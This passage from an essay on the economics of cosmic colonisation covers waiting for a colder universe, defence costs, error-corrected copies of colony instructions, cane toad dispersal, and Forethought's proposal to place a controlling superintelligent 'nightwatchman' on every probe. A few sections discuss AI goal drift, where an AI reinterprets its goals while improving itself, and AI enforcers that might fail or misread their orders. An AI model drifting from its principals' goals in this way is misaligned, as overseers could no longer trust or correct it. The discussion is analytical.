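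If Bennett and colleagues are right, haste wastes little until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the temperature differences within it. What remains then is the difference between that matter and the cooling background. If the matter has temperature *T*ᴿ and the background has temperature *T*, the number of bits it can still erase is proportional to

*T*ᴿ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᴿ/*T*).

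If the matter is ten times as warm as the background, using the temperature difference at once gives 6.7 units. Waiting about 120 billion years, until the background is a thousand times colder, gives 9,990. An owner that starts at once and keeps drawing on the difference as the background cools gets almost nothing after the first 6.7 units, because its matter cools at the same pace. Starting early at this stage wastes more than 99.9% of what was left. But Bennett and colleagues aren't sure that waiting would still be better in a more realistic model, since no insulation is perfect and matter exchanges heat with the background ever more slowly as the radiation thins out.

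### When defence is cheap

With a *q* of 1,000, deterrence takes about 0.1% of income. An owner then has little reason to fear losing its stock to an invader, so it can wait for a colder universe if waiting is worthwhile. Arms built for bargaining also lose most of their purpose if they can neither take nor damage territory.

Threats of destruction remain, because *q* measures how hard it is to take a system, and someone can trigger vacuum decay without taking one. If the threatened side always gives in, these threats move territory from cautious owners to reckless ones without destroying any of it. They become wasteful when someone misjudges a rival and carries out a threat.

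An armed peace would also still use some resources on speed, because strong defences work only if someone can operate them in time. Hanson worried that a neighbour running at full speed could do great damage before slower civilisations reacted. Most of a civilisation could still run slowly while a few fast guards protected it, but the guards would use a lot of power. If the negentropy that a computer loses to friction at each step is proportional to its speed, a machine running ten times as fast takes ten times as many steps and loses ten times as much on each, so it uses a hundred times the power. Guards that made up 1% of a civilisation's machines and ran ten times as fast as the rest would use about half of its power, even if no attack ever came.

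A civilisation that wanted to make its stock last would run most of its machines very slowly, which would widen the gap between them and the guards. If the guards had to run a thousand times as fast as everyone else, they would use half the power even if they were only one machine in a million. Guarding might take fewer machines if it only meant watching the sky and aiming lasers, and at one in ten million the guards would use about 9% of the power.

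## Can colonists be bound to stop competing?

Under Shulman's plan, colonists race for billions of years and then stop because instructions written before launch tell them to. An armed peace also uses few resources only while the owners still want it. Both require most colonies to keep their founders' intentions and new racers to stay rare. Hanson's model suggests that giving every colony exactly the same instructions could achieve this. Selection requires colonists to differ and pass on their differences, so it could not occur if all colonies ran identical instructions.

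### Copying the instructions

Computers can copy instructions far more accurately than living things can copy themselves. A human baby, for example, has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a civilisation with advanced AI could preserve even a very detailed statement of its values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, without losing any of it. The simplest method is to store several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. An error then survives only if most of the copies go wrong in the same place between two checks.

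Suppose a colony keeps copies of a gigabyte of instructions and compares them once a year, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping per year. The last column assumes a colony at each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

| Copies | Expected errors in one colony after a billion years | Expected errors in all colonies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | 8 × 10³¹ |
| 3 | 24 | 2 × 10²³ |
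| 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 million |
| 9 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01 |

Nine copies would leave about a 1% chance of even one wrong bit anywhere in the universe, and together they would weigh about five trillionths as much as a 30-gram payload.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a bug in the checking program, a saboteur or a nearby supernova could ruin all nine at once. If such an event had a one-in-a-billion chance of striking a given colony each year, about 63% of colonies would have suffered one after a billion years, however many copies they kept. A colony could recover by fetching a clean copy from a neighbour. It could also keep a short mathematical fingerprint of the original text to detect almost any accidental damage, though a saboteur might change the fingerprint too.

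### Same text, different behaviour

A colony can keep its instructions unchanged and still come to act differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two ways this could happen to an AI that starts out with good goals. People may learn that their original idea of a good goal was mistaken, or the AI may reinterpret its goals as it improves itself or builds a successor. A Eudaimonian colony would face both problems. Its founders told it to create happy lives, but they never encountered the kinds of mind it will be able to build a billion years later.

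According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), goals can drift in this way if agents keep adapting to their surroundings after their training ends. A probe in flight could go without adapting, but a colony that has to deal with neighbours and new weapons probably couldn't.

The same work discusses "intrinsification", in which agents first want something as a means and later come to want it for its own sake. Racing is an obvious candidate. In Hanson's 2008 essay, colonists at the frontier can find value and even happiness in their hard lives, which to them are how things have always been. After a few billion years of that, they might see an order to stop as a threat to their way of life, and they could turn into locusts even though their instructions had not changed at all.

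Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing digital copies of the founders' minds and consulting them when the instructions are unclear. Each consultation can start from the same stored copy, so small changes in interpretation don't build up. But the copies would learn about later events only from the colonists, who would also choose the questions.

Many changes in a colony's values wouldn't increase waste. If a colony meant to create happy lives uses its galaxy to make music instead, that is displacement, not waste. The standing cost, *s*, rises only if the colony loses its restraint or becomes so strange that its neighbours arm against it, as Torres feared.

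Politics could also defeat the instructions. Human institutions often change course because leaders die and their successors want something else. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI to remove much of this problem, since an AI system needn't age and can staff an institution with copies of itself. That works for a colony run by one mind, but the Eudaimonians want colonies full of people with lives of their own, who may disagree about whether to keep the founders' promises. A commenter on the forum post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that property is power, and that beyond a certain point those who have more use it to take from those who have less, legally or otherwise. If that is right, a faction that cares mainly about growth could gradually take over a colony that began evenly balanced.

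### One colony in a million

Suppose each settled colony has a one-in-a-million chance of turning to raiding in any period of a million years. After a billion years, about 0.1% of colonies will have turned. If defence is strong, the raiders can't take anyone else's territory, so they hold about 0.1% of the universe and the other colonies can mostly ignore them.

If defence is weak, raiders multiply. If their holdings double every 50 million years while victims are plentiful, they hold half of everything after about 690 million years and 99% after a billion. This assumes that they can strike anywhere. Raiders who could attack only their neighbours would spread more slowly. So colonies can tolerate a fair amount of drift if their defences are strong, but hardly any if their defences are weak.

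Error correction would preserve instructions to expand as fast as possible just as faithfully as instructions to show restraint. Hanson notes that one or two early colonists determined to win whatever the consequences could be enough to make everyone near the leading edge behave like optimal racers, given enough generations of competition. With perfect copying, those colonists' descendants would stay just as determined. More accurate copying therefore makes the outcome depend more on who gets to launch.

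### Cane toads

Cane toads have evolved to spread faster as they have invaded Australia. People brought them from the Americas and released them in the north-east in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, and they have been spreading ever since. In *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (2006), Ben Phillips and colleagues found that longer-legged toads moved faster and reached new areas first, and that toads at the invasion front had longer legs than those in long-established populations. The front's advance had increased from roughly 10 kilometres a year to more than 50 since the toads arrived. The cause resembles the one in Hanson's model. Only the fastest toads are at the front, so they breed with one another, and their young inherit the speed.

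*Rapid shifts in dispersal behavior on an expanding range edge*, by Tom Lindström and colleagues (2013), examines what happened next at one site in tropical Australia, where researchers had radio-tracked toads for the first eight years after the invasion arrived. Lindström and colleagues fitted a model that divided each toad's movements into periods of staying around one place and of travelling. The pioneers travelled for longer at a time, and moved farther and straighter when they did. The model predicts that a pioneer would end the year more than twice as far from its starting point as a toad tracked there a few years later.

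This may not mean that racers settle down, because the fastest toads keep moving with the front and slower ones arrive behind them. Hanson guessed in 2000 that slower colonists would likewise fill the interior of colonised space.

Toads that travel less may also compete in other ways. Jayna DeVore and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of targeted cannibalism and cannibal-induced defenses in invasive populations of cane toads*, compared tadpoles from Australia with tadpoles from the species' native range. The Australian tadpoles were more inclined to eat younger members of their own species, and hatchlings strongly attracted them but not the native tadpoles. Australian hatchlings had evolved defences in response. They can develop faster through their most vulnerable stage, but those that do so perform worse in the next. DeVore and colleagues think that crowding in invasive populations may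 favour this kind of conflict. The worse performance is a small-scale example of an ongoing loss from competition, since it results from the hatchlings' defence against their own species.

Toads are a weak analogy for colonists in space. They can't plan to stop, and sexual reproduction reshuffles their genes in every generation, whereas a probe could carry the same instructions for ever. A toad that reaches a pond first also can't keep others out, so toads are no evidence about owners with strong defences. They are better evidence about colonists who reproduce with variation and have no rules.

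### Rules before departure

Hanson's central government has to impose its rules before varied colonists get too far away, and it could have little time to do so. If someone leaves without permission at 99% of light speed, police who follow ten years later at 99.9% need about 1,100 years to catch up.

A civilisation without rivals would lose little by taking its time over the rules, but getting rivals to wait is harder. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that long delays sometimes require more agreement between countries and companies than is feasible. It describes settling other questions early, such as how to allocate property in space and restrict weapons there, as especially promising.

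Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. It also suggests that countries could agree now to rules that take effect later, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. People who think rapid expansion is decades away might find such a promise easy to make, though according to the essay, the same belief keeps them from taking the subject seriously.

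People could also use the time to practise. A reader of Forethought's later proposal suggested increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and then doing it again. The reader estimated that about seven more tenfold increases would bring people to their share of a Dyson swarm around the Sun. People would learn how rich owners misbehave while those owners were still close enough for others to stop them.

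The most detailed recent plan for dividing up space is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which governments delay superintelligent AI until 2040. One co-author, Ryan Greenblatt, argued with Wei Dai about how much a race would burn. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and lists its supplement on space governance under "Speculative Analysis". According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement considers handing out 10% of space resources at once, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. It also considers making people wait before they can sell their shares.

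A division agreed in advance removes the reason to race for galaxies, but people may compete over the division instead. The supplement itself warns that if people expect shares to depend on bargaining power, they will compete for that power when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that permanent ownership makes this worse, because everyone wants to grab as much as possible before ownership is fixed. Handing out shares in stages lets people correct earlier mistakes in later rounds, but a commenter on the post pointed out that people could clone themselves to collect more shares.

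This is a good trade in terms of resources. The rivals have only one solar system between them before departure, so they can't waste more than that, and 10²² stars remain. They could still lose everything if their competition led to a war that nobody survived.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Property rights agreed on Earth still need someone to enforce them in other galaxies. The AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing the possibility of putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe sent to another star. This would be a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. In August 2026 the research organisation Forethought developed the idea into a proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. Forethought says that various people interested in the long-term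 future had been thinking along these lines for some time before the supplement.

Like Torres, Forethought expects punishment from afar to come too late, in this case perhaps by millions of years. Each neighbour of a conquered galaxy would also rather strengthen its own defences and leave punishment, which would take a lot of resources, to someone else. A footnote cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. Even at the speed of light, a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

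Punishment is also useless against someone who destroys everything, so the nightwatchmen have to prevent violations. They would enforce a short universal code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. They would also stop any probe that broke rules against wasteful racing. Forethought doesn't specify these rules, but they might limit how much of a star a colony could use for launches or how many probes it could send to one target.

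Each nightwatchman would keep what the proposal calls a decisive strategic advantage over its colony, meaning that nothing the colonists built could defeat it. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industry and check every new superintelligence. No probe could leave without a copy of the nightwatchman, so the enforcers would spread as fast as the colonists. Unlike a treaty, a nightwatchman wouldn't need the consent of Carlsmith's locusts, which have no reason to accept a bargain.

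Forethought would exempt from the rules very slow probes and probes that can't replicate, since neither could win a race. But a nightwatchman has to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later.

Colonies could also choose to have nightwatchmen enforce their contracts. Without nightwatchmen, someone in the Milky Way could keep a promise to someone in Andromeda for two million years before learning that the other side had cheated. Neighbours who wanted to pool their mass in one black hole would have an enforcer they could all trust.

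### What could go wrong with the watchmen

The first drawback Forethought lists is lock-in. A code that forbids too much and is hard to change could end moral and social progress everywhere. A code that forbids too little would leave loopholes, and rogue actors could try to rewrite one that is easy to change. The proposal therefore lets legitimate authorities send updates, for instance after a vote of everyone affected. But most colonists could never send a message home, so their votes could not be counted centrally. Forethought also notes that the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre. In most of the universe, the code would therefore consist of what the founders wrote and any amendments that arrived in time.

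If all the nightwatchmen are identical, one bug could leave every colony under a faulty ruler. Using different designs would reduce that danger but increase the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony fails. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that every colony fails is negligible, but the chance that at least a tenth of them fail is almost 10%.

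Whether one nightwatchman design is better than ten, each guarding a tenth of the universe, depends on the harm. For wasteful racing, the average share of colonies without a working nightwatchman is 1% either way, but using ten designs makes it very unlikely that all of them fail. For vacuum decay, one unguarded tenth of the universe may be enough to destroy the rest, so ten designs are almost ten times as dangerous as one. Putting three different designs in every colony, and letting any of them veto a dangerous act, would cut the chance of failure to one in a million. But a single faulty nightwatchman could then also veto acts it was never meant to prevent.

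Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With 10²² colonies, keeping it to 0.01 would require each nightwatchman to have at most a 10⁻²⁴ chance of ever failing. Error-correcting codes can make stored text that reliable, but nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence will interpret its orders as reliably. Rules against racing don't require nightwatchmen to be nearly so reliable. If one fails after every neighbouring system has a well-defended owner, its colony has nowhere to expand. An early failure would do much more harm, because the unguarded colony could send unguarded probes to galaxies that nobody else had reached.

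The third drawback is surveillance. A nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to block its monitoring, which might mean watching every large industrial site. Some people would value the future less for that reason alone. Forethought answers that the monitoring could vary with the danger, from very strict for vacuum decay to lax for unpaid taxes. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do only what they are ordered to do, and says it would probably oppose the scheme if they can't.

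### The guard's share

Resources spent on nightwatchmen belong in *s* to the extent that they continue to restrain rivals. A nightwatchman needs enough force to defeat whatever the colonists can build before it notices, so enforcement takes fewer resources when surveillance is closer. If the colonists could secretly turn 5% of their industry to weapons, the nightwatchman might need roughly 5% of the colony's resources. If it could detect a diversion of 0.01%, it would need only about 0.01%, plus whatever the monitoring used.

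Nightwatchmen would replace most of the weapons that owners would otherwise keep against one another. If defence is so strong that deterrence takes only 0.1% of income, a nightwatchman that took 1% would use more than it saved, so it would be worth having only if it also prevented something worse, such as vacuum decay. Between neighbouring stars, arms alone might not keep the peace, so a nightwatchman would be well worth having even if it took 10%.

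The nightwatchmen could also stop anyone from running weapons or warships at full speed. The owners' fast guards could then run more slowly too and use less power.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable system has an owner and, ideally, cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies out of contact. A disaster in one place could then no longer spread to the others. Most lives might come after that, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance, and an even smaller fraction if civilisations wait billions of years before using their resources. Forethought concedes that once the nightwatchmen are off, nothing would prevent a colony from creating suffering.

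Another difficulty with the suggestion is that owners within the same group of galaxies stay in contact. If their nightwatchmen switched off once the group was alone, these owners would have to start arming at once, or trust neighbours who had never before been free to attack them. Keeping the nightwatchmen on would avoid this, but surveillance would then last far longer. If the group loses contact with the others after 150 billion years and its civilisations last for ten trillion, surveillance would cover all of that time instead of 1.5% of it.
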